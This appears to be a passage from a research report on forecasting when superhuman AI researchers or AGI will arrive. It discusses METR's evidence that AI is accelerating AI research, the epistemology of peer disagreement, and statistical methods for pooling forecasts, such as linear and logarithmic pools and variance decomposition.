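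The group responded by using several methods. They kept only the model's simulations that matched the new acceleration, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering simulations like this is ordinary Bayesian updating if the model is roughly right, but if the model has a structural mistake, the few remaining simulations may match the new figure for the wrong reasons, and the later dates they predict would be unreliable. The group expected the event at some point in 2027 rather than adopting the February date.

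They also looked for the cause of their error in both the inputs and the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerned AI coding at close to the Automated Coder level. Davidson likewise thought that AI might be helping more with coding than expected or might be better at other parts of AI research, though the cause could also be something else. Which explanation is right matters for the date, because the gains from help with coding could run out once coding is fully automated, while better research judgement could keep speeding up progress.

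Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew an even stronger conclusion from METR's figures. Progress depends partly on training computation, which AI had not sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raised this to about 10-fold because the easiest ideas have already been found. That is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally. With an uplift of 10 instead of 2, the simple formula from August gives a wait of 5 months instead of 21.

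The square root is also an assumption. It treats labour and experiments as equally important, which means labour must rise about 6-fold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If discovery instead grows with labour to the power 0.7, a 3.7-fold rise is enough, and if the power is 0.3, labour must rise 21-fold.

### Objections to the November dates

METR's central figure depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies gives 1.4. If AI causes 80% of the increase, 1.4 implies an AI-driven acceleration of 1.3. Readers can't determine which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

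Part of the rise may also come from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user redrew METR's graph and found that it fits fairly well with a jump when Anthropic introduced a larger kind of model, followed by progress 63% faster than before. A forecaster should not treat a one-off jump as a trend, but the faster pace would still be a large change.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but experiments are a separate use. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, quadrupling the computation for experiments would double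 the speed of discovery without any help from AI. This growth depends on buying chips, so it would not feed on itself the way acceleration driven by AI would.

Tadepalli's other objection is about what happens after AI research is automated. Many people who predict late dates think AI will then lack data from other kinds of work, which no amount of AI research can supply. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change their minds about this. The objection is a good reason to doubt the group's 35% to 65% chance of AI matching top experts in nearly everything before 2028, but it does not affect the date for a superhuman AI researcher.

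*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes forecasts based on time horizons. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of time horizon doubled every 4 months, a ratio of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. Slower growth is a more serious problem than a fixed ratio, because the delay gets longer the further ahead one looks. This evidence weakens the time-horizon method in particular, but METR's estimate of acceleration doesn't depend on that method.

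Others accepted the direction of the update but not its size. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot. Mowshowitz also asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress. Anyone who believed those statements should have updated their forecast months before November, leaving little to change then.

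### The same evidence and two starting points

Forecasters can share a model and interpret the evidence the same way but still reach very different forecasts. For example, two people might agree that the hazard is either 20% or 2% a year. The first thinks the two are equally likely, as in the earlier example of an uncertain hazard, while the second gives the 20% hazard only a 10% chance. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely under the 20% hazard as under the 2% hazard.

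| | Weight on fast hazard before | Median wait before | Weight on fast hazard after | Median wait after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 9 years | 80% | 5 years |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 29 years | 31% | 17 years |

Both updated correctly, but their medians are still about 12 years apart. The second forecaster would reach a median of 5 years only if the evidence were about 28 times as likely under the fast hazard as under the slow one. The first forecaster's median would then be between 3 and 4 years, so strong enough evidence does bring their medians close together.

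That depends on the two forecasters agreeing about what the evidence means. Suppose the second thinks much the same thing would have happened anyway, as Erdil did about impressive new systems. He might then count the evidence as only 1.5 times as likely under the fast hazard. His median would fall only from 29 years to 27, while the first forecaster's would still fall from 9 to 5, so the gap between them would grow from 20 years to 22.

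## Whether other people's disagreement should widen your forecast

In the last example, two forecasters updated on the same evidence and ended 22 years apart. If they compare forecasts, each learns that another well-informed person predicts a very different date. Each could then move towards the other's date, widen their own range of dates, or change nothing.

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. If their probabilities are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal, even if each person has private evidence they haven't shared. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

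For example, a friend rolls a die out of sight and asks Nadia and Tom how likely it is to show a 2 or a 3. The friend tells Nadia whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and tells Tom whether it is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Both of them know what kind of hint the other gets. The die shows a 1. Nadia knows that it is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Tom knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 2/3. They take turns to say their probabilities aloud:

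1. Nadia says 1/2. She would have said the same after the hint "3–4", so Tom learns only that the number isn't 5 or 6. He knew that already and stays at 2/3.
2. Tom says 2/3. This tells Nadia that the number is low, which she also knew already, so she stays at 1/2.
3. Nadia says 1/2 again. If her hint had been "3–4", Tom's answer would have shown her that the number was 3, and she would now say 1. Tom can therefore rule out 3, and he moves to 1/2.

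After the first step, Tom and Nadia each know the other's probability, but they still disagree. This is consistent with the theorem because Tom doesn't yet know that Nadia knows his probability. If her hint had been "3–4", she couldn't have told whether he had heard "low" or "high". Two more announcements end the disagreement, although neither Tom nor Nadia has revealed a hint.

AI forecasters still disagree in public. Kokotajlo and Erdil published their dates, discussed them in writing in 2023 and talked again in November 2026. No one has perfect common knowledge, but hearing the same dates again would probably not close the gap. The missing condition is more likely a common prior. In the 2023 dialogue, the participants still gave different answers about a hypothetical series of events, mainly because they had started from different odds. Those odds already reflected years of evidence, so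 they were not priors in the strictest sense.

Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest a source of such differences in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about history and technological change in general. The main disputes are over whether intelligence has to be biological, what time frame suits a technological prediction, and what path technology follows over the long run. Technical knowledge of current AI doesn't settle any of these. Fisher and Severini analyse published arguments and don't measure anyone's probabilities, so their work can't show how many years of a gap between forecasts come from this source. Mistakes in reasoning presumably account for some of the gap too, since Aumann's theorem also assumes that people update their beliefs flawlessly.

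### Where a prior came from

People with different priors can disagree forever without breaking any rule of probability. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that they must also disagree about how they came to have those priors. If you learned that your firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs, you would have good reason to drop it. Similarly, if you happened to inherit a gene for optimism and your sister did not, that chance difference would be no reason to think your optimism is more accurate than her pessimism.

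To make this precise, Hanson imagines each person at an earlier point, before knowing which prior they or anyone else will have. The probabilities a person would hold at that point are their "pre-prior", *q*. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, is that a person's actual prior must match what the pre-prior gives after they learn who received which prior. For two people with priors *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first person's probability for an event *E* must satisfy

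*q*(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*₁(*E*).

Among the priors based on elapsed time, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gave a 9% chance, as of 2020, of AGI by 2036, and one with 1/1000 gave 1.5%. If you hold the first prior and a colleague holds the second, pre-rationality requires your pre-prior to give 9% in the actual world and 1.5% in a world where the two of you had received each other's priors. You would have to believe that AGI by 2036 is six times as likely in the actual world as in the swapped one. That is hard to believe if your priors came from your temperaments or your teachers, because the date of AGI doesn't depend on which of you had which temperament or teacher. If swapping the priors doesn't change the chance of AGI, pre-rationality requires both priors to give the same probability.

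A forecaster can avoid this conclusion by believing that their own prior came from a more reliable process than other people's. Their knowledge of the history of technology can't support that belief by itself, because Hanson treats knowledge as information rather than as part of the prior, and a colleague could learn it too. Temperament supports the belief even less. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed his worry about AI causing human extinction to being "mildly depressed". His worry was about the danger of AI, not its date, but if a forecaster's early or late date has a similar origin, Hanson's argument gives them a reason to doubt it.

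The argument has limits. Pre-rationality is an extra requirement, and someone who accepts only the rules of probability and Bayes' rule can reject it. A critic can also ask where the pre-prior came from. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which prior the two forecasters should share. It mainly shows that a forecaster cannot dismiss a disagreement just by saying "we have different priors."

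### Moving towards a peer

Philosophers have asked what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as good at judging the question as they are. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who each divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 a person and the other $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is more tired than usual. Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely. He also thinks people should move toward a peer's view when the evidence calls for judgement. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 55% and an equally accurate colleague with the same data puts it at 45%, the first should lower their estimate.

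Christensen challenges the permissivist view that both forecasts could be rational. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient. The first gives 65% to a diagnosis whose treatment is excruciating, and the second gives 65% to a different diagnosis. If the first doctor admits that his colleague's probabilities have just as much support as his own, it seems wrong for him to order the painful treatment just because he happens to favor the first diagnosis.

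Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a peer judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you could reasonably be 70% sure you were right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge, even though your only evidence was that your peer's answers differed from yours. Elga finds this absurd and argues that your confidence in each disagreement should be 50%.

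Equal weight applies only to peers. Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think, before working through it, that the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. If you knew that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, you might expect to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days. You should then be 80% confident that you're right when one arises.

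### Holding steady

Thomas Kelly is the best-known opponent of equal weight. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argued that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself tend to undermine your view. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, is more moderate but still rejects equal weight. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim, and you say 0.2 while a peer misreads the evidence and says 0.8. Equal weight requires you both to move to 0.5. Kelly accepts that you might have to move a little, but thinks it very implausible that you should move as far as the person who made the mistake. If you did, only the two opinions would count, and the original evidence would make no difference.

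Kelly also describes two peers who both misread evidence that supports a probability of 0.3. One says 0.7 and the other says 0.9. If they split the difference, they settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view this is now the reasonable probability for them to have, even though neither of their original opinions was justified. On Kelly's own "Total Evidence View", what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it.

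Kelly's view seems right about what makes a belief reasonable, but it is difficult to use because the peer who misread the evidence also thinks he read it correctly. Someone can settle a dispute over a bill by checking the sum, but nobody can yet check whether Kokotajlo or Erdil has drawn the right date from the evidence about AI. A forecaster who doesn't change a forecast in response to disagreement may be doing what Kelly allows, or may be the one who misread the evidence.

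Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some peers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it must become less confident in it. This is a reason to doubt the exact rule, but not to ignore other people. Someone who thought "move halfway" and "don't move" equally likely to be right might compromise by moving a quarter of the way toward a peer's forecast.

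### The argument for broad timelines

Ord's essay for Forethought applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Ord argues that most people should have neither short nor long timelines but broad ones. The argument has four premises:

1. Very well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive, and the disagreement has lasted.
2. You can't tell which of them sees the question most clearly. When you disagree with a peer, the peer sees it more clearly about half the time.
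3. Each of their views therefore deserves real weight in your forecast.
4. If you give real weight to dates that lie far apart, your distribution will be broad.

Your own distribution should therefore be broad. Ord adds, as a separate reason, that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

The first premise is true, although the disagreement has changed. Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short timelines" used to mean 10 to 20 years, while "long" ones meant there was no sign of AGI coming in the next 30 years. Many people on the "long" side now say 10 or 20 years. Both sides now forecast earlier dates, but they still disagree. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". The LEAP experts, asked more than a year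 later about a different threshold, put a quarter of their conditional probability after 2065.

Ord's separate reason for a broad forecast is now weaker. The essay's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which has a long tail of late dates, but Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was fairly narrow. The case for a broad forecast therefore depends more on the disagreement between experts.

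The fourth premise holds for anyone with a narrow forecast, even if they give the other side little weight. Suppose you are certain that AGI will arrive by 2032, while a colleague is certain that it will arrive after 2040. If you think there is a 15% chance that the colleague is the one to trust, you must give a 15% chance to dates after 2040. Your 90th percentile then moves from before 2032 to after 2040, although your median moves only to your old 59th percentile. To keep your 80% interval entirely before 2032, you would have to give the colleague less than 10%. The argument therefore doesn't depend on equal weight, since even someone who gives their own judgement five times as much weight as the colleague's gives the colleague about 17%.

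Disagreement can also narrow a very broad forecast. The hyperbolic distribution with a median of 12 years has a 90th percentile of 108 years. If a forecaster who holds it gives 30% weight to a colleague who is sure that AGI will come within two years, the 90th percentile falls to 72 years. The 10th percentile also moves earlier, but by at most 1.3 years, because it was only 1.3 years away. How other people's disagreement changes the width of a forecast therefore depends on how wide the forecast was to begin with.

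### Who counts as a peer

The second premise is the most doubtful. Critics of the equal weight view complain that it would leave people with no firm opinions about politics, morality or philosophy, since they have clever opponents on all of these. Elga replies that people seldom count such opponents as peers. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also disagreed about whether humans have souls, how to treat terminally ill infants and what place rights have in ethics. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these questions, and so expects the other to be wrong about abortion too. If they set aside all the linked questions, they have too little left to judge each other by.

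AI forecasts also depend on linked questions. Someone who trusts compute-based models will probably think Erdil is wrong about more than the date. They may also think he misjudges how much evidence impressive new systems provide and how likely it is that everyone has missed something important. Erdil can say the same about them. By Elga's standard, neither has to treat the other as a peer on the date of AGI, so it is too hasty to conclude that specialists who have spent years on these questions should expect to be right only "half the time" when they disagree.

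But some disagreements about AI are much shallower. In 2023, for example, Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on the same kind of model. People that close in outlook have good grounds to count each other as peers, and giving each other's views equal weight would then require them to revise their forecasts substantially. A reader who has never built a model of AI progress can also reasonably treat the two sides as peers, because they have no long chain of linked opinions with which to disqualify either one. Ord's argument, which he addresses to "most of us", works for most people.

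It works less well as advice to the specialists, but it partly applies to them too. Elga's view still gives a less reliable adviser reduced weight, and 15% was enough to widen the forecast above. To keep a narrow range of dates, a specialist has to be over 90% sure of being a better judge than everyone whose dates fall outside it.

### Copying, records and private evidence

Experts don't form their opinions independently. If nine forecasters take their date from a tenth, their agreement is little more evidence than the tenth's opinion. Elga notes that a person with many peers has to consider how independently those peers reached their conclusions. The AI Futures forecasters share a model and all revised their dates after the same METR estimate, so a reader shouldn't count their forecasts as several independent pieces of evidence for 2027.

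Copying is a good reason to give a popular view less weight, but it doesn't support a narrow forecast. Copying usually brings people's opinions closer together, so if they still disagree widely, independent opinions might have differed even more.

A second objection is that some forecasters have better records than others and deserve more weight. Elga's view is consistent with this, since it ties weight to the chance of being right. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and almost nobody has a long record on the arrival of AGI. Records would justify a narrow forecast only if they were good enough to give everyone with very different dates less than 10% of the weight.

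Other people's opinions can also make a forecast sharper. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, take up an example of Christensen's in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, but it should rise, because two people are less likely to have made the same mistake than one. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect "synergy", and their simplest rule for combining two probabilities *p* and *q* is

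*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

For the two doctors, the result is over 99.8%. This might seem to weaken the case for broad forecasts, since a forecaster who finds that several others predict similar dates could become more confident in those dates.

But the rule assumes independent evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* explains that, for opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, so any evidence you share is counted twice. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If each gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday because of the usual climate, they should all stay at 80% after comparing notes. Two people can correct for shared evidence by multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds that the shared evidence supports. For example, if two forecasters each give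 a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 based on exactly the same evidence, the corrected forecast is still 70%.

| What the two forecasters share | Combined chance |
|---|---|
| No evidence, only a starting probability of 50% | 84% |
| Evidence that supports 60% | 78% |
| All of their evidence, which supports 70% | 70% |

Most AI forecasters study the same benchmarks, the same trends in computing power and the same few reports, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. Synergy also sharpens a forecast only when people agree. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 10%, the rule gives 50%, the same as a simple average.

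A last objection comes from people who know something that others don't. Elga imagines deferring to a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain, when he has secretly seeded the clouds to cause it. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, because she doesn't know about the seeding. He should believe what she would believe if she knew. Similarly, an Anthropic employee who has seen the evidence that METR had to redact needn't move their forecast towards those of outsiders who haven't seen it, and the outsiders have some reason to move theirs towards the employee's.

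This excuse covers only disagreement that would end if outsiders saw the private evidence, so the employee has to consider what they would think after seeing it. Some would still disagree. Tadepalli's doubts about superintelligence in 2027, for instance, were partly about what happens after AI has automated AI research, and seeing more of Anthropic's internal data might not resolve them. Someone outside the companies who relies on published evidence can't use this excuse.

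### What happened when forecasters talked

These arguments are about what forecasters should do. A tournament in 2022 gives some evidence of what they do. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the results on AI. One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would be able to do four things:

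- pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions across many expert fields
- solve interview-level programming problems
- learn a classic video game from no more than about 100 hours of play

Only some participants answered this question. The last column shows how the spread of their individual median dates, measured by standard deviation, changed over the tournament.

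| Group | Forecasters answering | Group's median date | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | Down 38% |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 | Up 35% |

A second question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' spread on this question fell by 42%, while the AI experts' spread rose by 207%.

The expert groups were too small to show with much confidence that discussion drives specialists apart. Nine people answered the first question and five the second. Suppose nine experts had started with dates five years apart, from 2030 to 2070. If only the last expert moved, from 2070 to 2091, the standard deviation would rise by 35% while the median stayed at 2050. The finding that discussion brought the superforecasters closer together is more reliable because more than 30 of them took part.

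Their convergence may still not have made them more accurate, since Kelly's two mistaken peers also converged. The tournament rewarded forecasters on long-range questions for predicting what others would answer, which may have encouraged some of them to move towards the group. Superforecasters may also more easily see one another as peers, since they share a method and have similar records, while AI experts may each trust their own specialism. The tournament didn't test any of these explanations. When it ended, the two groups' median dates were still 14 years apart.

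If the experts' spread did grow, they didn't necessarily reason badly. People who interpret an argument differently can disagree more after hearing it, as the two forecasters in the last section did. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that polarisation can be rational even when people can predict it, though only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

The forecasters' opinions were also less settled than their dates suggest. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can't account for differences that large, so anyone giving these forecasters weight would first have to decide which of their answers to use.

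The forecast dates are now outdated, because the participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some later exchanges were much smaller. After the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo moved his dates later for a time and Erdil moved his earlier, bringing their forecasts closer together. But they cited new arguments and new facts, which can move even a forecaster who gives no weight to anyone else's opinion, so neither change shows that they conciliated in Elga's sense.

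## Combining several forecasts into one

Someone who gives weight to both Kokotajlo and Erdil still needs a rule for combining their two distributions. Different rules can give medians more than a decade apart, even with the same forecasts and weights.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose Ines is sure that the hazard of AGI is 20% a year and Karl is sure that it is 2%, so their medians are 3.5 and 35 years. (In an earlier example, one person couldn't decide between these two hazards.) A reader trusts Ines and Karl equally and wants a single forecast.

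A linear pool averages their probabilities:

*F*(*t*) = 0.5 × *F*ᵢ(*t*) + 0.5 × *F*ₖ(*t*).

Ines gives an 86% chance of AGI within ten years and Karl gives 18%, so the pool gives 52%. Its median is 9 years, the same as for the undecided person. The medians match because a linear pool combines forecasts as if one forecaster were right and each forecaster's weight were the chance of being that one.

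A logarithmic pool multiplies their probability densities, after raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. With two equal weights, that means taking the square root of the product:

√(0.2e^(−0.2*t*) × 0.02e^(−0.02*t*)) ∝ e^(−0.11*t*).

The result is an exponential distribution with a hazard of 11% a year and a median of 6.3 years. A date gets much probability in this pool only if both forecasters find it reasonably likely. Karl thinks a wait of more than 50 years is quite possible, but Ines almost rules it out, so its pooled probability is very low. If either of them gave a date zero probability, its pooled probability would also be zero. The method therefore assumes that people who rule something out have good reason to.

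Without the square root, the hazards would add up to 22% and the median would be 3.2 years, earlier than either forecaster's. Plain multiplication, like the rule for synergy described earlier, suits forecasters with separate evidence, but AI forecasters share most of theirs.

Combining only the medians is simpler. The plain average of 3.5 and 35 years is about 19 years. It treats the two medians as measurements of one quantity, each as likely to be ten years too late as ten years too early. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 11 years. It suits errors that work as ratios, where an estimate is as likely to be three times the true value as a third of it.

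With a larger group, one can also take the median of the medians, which is the date given by the person in the middle. This assumes only that the middle person is a good guide, and it protects against extreme answers. In the data that Adamczewski reanalysed, AI researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A group of two has no middle person, so the usual convention is to average the two dates, which again gives 19 years.

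The table applies the last two kinds of average to whole distributions by averaging the forecasters' dates at every percentile. It also includes the geometric mean of odds, which takes each date, multiplies the forecasters' odds of arrival by then, and takes the square root of the product.

| Forecast | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3.5 years | 0.5 to 12 years |
| Karl | 35 years | 5 to 115 years |
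| Logarithmic pool | 6.3 years | 1 to 21 years |
| Linear pool | 9 years | 1 to 80 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9 years | 1.6 to 24 years |
| Geometric mean of dates | 11 years | 1.7 to 36 years |
| Plain average of dates | 19 years | 2.9 to 63 years |

If we count from the end of 2026, the "consensus date" could be early 2033 or early 2046. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds always have the same median for two equally weighted forecasters, because two people's odds multiply to 1 exactly when their probabilities add to 1. But here the upper end of one interval is more than three times as far away as the upper end of the other.

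Which of these is the best compromise depends on how one measures the distance between forecasts. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, looks for the combined forecast with the smallest average distance from the forecasts that go into it. For a large family of distance measures, including squared error, this is the linear pool. For a distance based on the logarithm of the probability, it is either the logarithmic pool or the linear pool, depending on the direction in which one measures the distance.

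Published dates also come from different ways of combining forecasts. The LEAP experts' 2050 is the median of their individual answers, while the 2023 researcher survey's 2047 date for machines doing every task comes from averaging probabilities. The difference between the two years can therefore reflect the method used as well as the experts' opinions.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

If five years pass without AGI, a reader who formed the linear pool at the start and updates it as the undecided person did gets a median further wait of 18 years. Another reader, who pools Ines's and Karl's current forecasts with equal weights, gets 9 years, because Ines and Karl each believe in a constant hazard and so haven't changed their forecasts of the remaining wait.

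The logarithmic pool gives 6.3 years either way. New evidence multiplies both densities by the same likelihood, so the square root of their product contains that likelihood once, as if the reader had updated the pool directly. But the reader never learns from the wait that Karl may be the better forecaster. With a linear pool, 18 years is the right answer, and the second reader was wrong to keep trusting Ines as much as before.

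### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default. Krüger shows that they are the best fixed weights for a linear pool if all the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair differs by the same expected amount.

The second condition clearly fails when several forecasters share a model, as those at the AI Futures Project do. Suppose three people give Ines's forecast and one gives Karl's. If each person gets equal weight, the linear pool's median is 5 years. If all four are equally accurate on average, Krüger's formula instead gives the three a combined weight of one half and Karl the other half, which returns the median to 9 years.

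Epoch AI combined published models and forecasts of transformative AI using weights based on its team's judgement. Each team member estimated how likely it was that a model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate, or that a forecaster was well calibrated on the question, and the team averaged these estimates. It warned against reading the weights as exact degrees of belief. It also warned that the sources define the event differently, a problem that weighting cannot fix. The seven central dates compared at the start of this report have a median of 2038 and an average of 2037, but they concern several events, so neither year is a forecast for any single event.

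### Where a linear pool's variance comes from

A linear pool is wide if the individual forecasts are wide or far apart. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each cause.

Let forecaster *i* have weight *w*ᵢ, mean date *μ*ᵢ and variance *σ*ᵢ². The pool's mean is *μ* = Σ*w*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ. For any date *T*,

*T* − *μ* = (*T* − *μ*ᵢ) + (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*).

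Now square both sides and average over forecaster *i*'s own distribution. The square of the first bracket becomes *σ*ᵢ². The cross term disappears, because *T* − *μ*ᵢ averages zero, and the square of the second bracket is a constant. Averaging over the forecasters then gives

pool's variance = Σ*w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ*w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)².

The first sum is the average of the individual variances, and the second is the variance of the individual means, or "disagreement". Ines's forecast has a mean of 5 years and a variance of 25, and Karl's has a mean of 50 years and a variance of 2,500, so the average variance is 1,262.5. The pool's mean is 27.5 years, which is 22.5 years from each individual mean, so the disagreement is 22.5², or about 506. The pool's total variance is therefore about 1,769.

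Disagreement therefore makes up only 29% of the variance, although the two medians differ by a factor of ten. Nearly all the rest is Karl's own uncertainty. The share due to disagreement rises to 45% if we measure the wait by its logarithm rather than in years. If either forecast gives some chance to "never", or has a tail as heavy as the hyperbolic distribution's, the variance in years is infinite or undefined and can't be divided this way.

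### LEAP's 49% and 51%

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses this formula to compare each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Across the first three waves of questions, in 2025, the experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and their disagreement 51%.

Experts gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each quantity, and the researchers fitted a curve to each expert's three numbers. They used one family of curves for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and another for quantities with only one limit. They then combined the curves in a linear pool and split its variance. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, so the shape of the tails comes mostly from the researchers' choice of curve. Because variance is very sensitive to the tails, the 49% and 51% are less precise than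 they look.

The split also varied between questions. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The total standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. For the share of new drug sales in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered with AI, the experts' own uncertainty made up only 41% of the variance. Among members of the public, own uncertainty made up 37% across all questions, so the public disagreed more relative to their stated uncertainty than the experts did.

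Some disagreement may arise only because people read a question differently. The researchers dropped a question about AI teaching tools in schools because panelists had interpreted it in opposite ways.

The 49% and 51% describe forecasts of things like electricity use and driverless taxis. They don't cover when AGI will arrive, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in its eighth wave. The split for AGI could be quite different, and fitting the same kind of curve to an unconditional AGI date would assign no probability to AGI never arriving.

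### When the pool is too wide

LEAP's researchers warn that a linear pool is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) show in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* that if each forecaster's stated variance is correct on average, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement.

Suppose three independent influences determine the date of an event, each with a variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 years). One forecaster knows the first influence, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. Each forecaster correctly states a variance of 32 for the two influences they don't know. The average of their central dates misses half of the first influence, half of the second and all of the third, so its squared error averages 4 + 4 + 16 = 24. Their expected disagreement is 8. The linear pool adds this to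 32, giving a variance of 40, which is 16 too high.

The general proof uses the fact that, for any outcome, the forecasters' average squared error equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement. Averaging the forecasts therefore reduces squared error by the amount of disagreement, because individual errors partly cancel. Disagreement also makes the pool less confident by the same amount.

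Krüger has since extended the result to scores for whole distributions and for yes-or-no questions. It therefore also applies to questions such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040, which don't require calculating the variance of a date.

All this assumes that individuals state their own uncertainty correctly. If they are overconfident, the extra width can be useful, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives this as a reason linear pools have often worked well. Knüppel and Krüger think their condition is most relevant to forecasts from statistical models, since fitting a model already involves trying to get its variance right. Most AI forecasts rely much more on judgement.

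LEAP's figures suggest that the condition fails for its experts. By the identity above, if their stated variances were right on average, the squared error of their average forecast would equal their average variance minus their disagreement. That would be 49% minus 51% of the total variation, or −2%, but a squared error can't be negative. A gap this small could come from the fitted curves, but even an equal split would require the average forecast to be exactly right every time. For drug sales in 2030, the result is 41% minus 59%, or −18%. The experts' distributions were therefore probably too narrow, unless their disagreement in these surveys was unusually large.

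By the same arithmetic, the linear pool has the right width only if the mean squared error of individual experts is 49% plus twice 51%, or 151%, of the pool's variance. That is about three times the variance they stated, so their typical errors would be about 1.75 times their stated standard deviations. The pool is too wide if the experts are less overconfident than that, and too narrow if they are more overconfident.

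For AI dates, much depends on what the disagreement is about. If Ines and Karl are equally likely to have the true hazard, and one of them does, the linear pool is exactly right. Ines states a variance of 25, but her squared error would average 2,275. Karl's would also average 2,275, which is less than the 2,500 he states. On average, they understate their squared errors by about 1,012, which is twice their disagreement, so the pool's extra width cancels their overconfidence.

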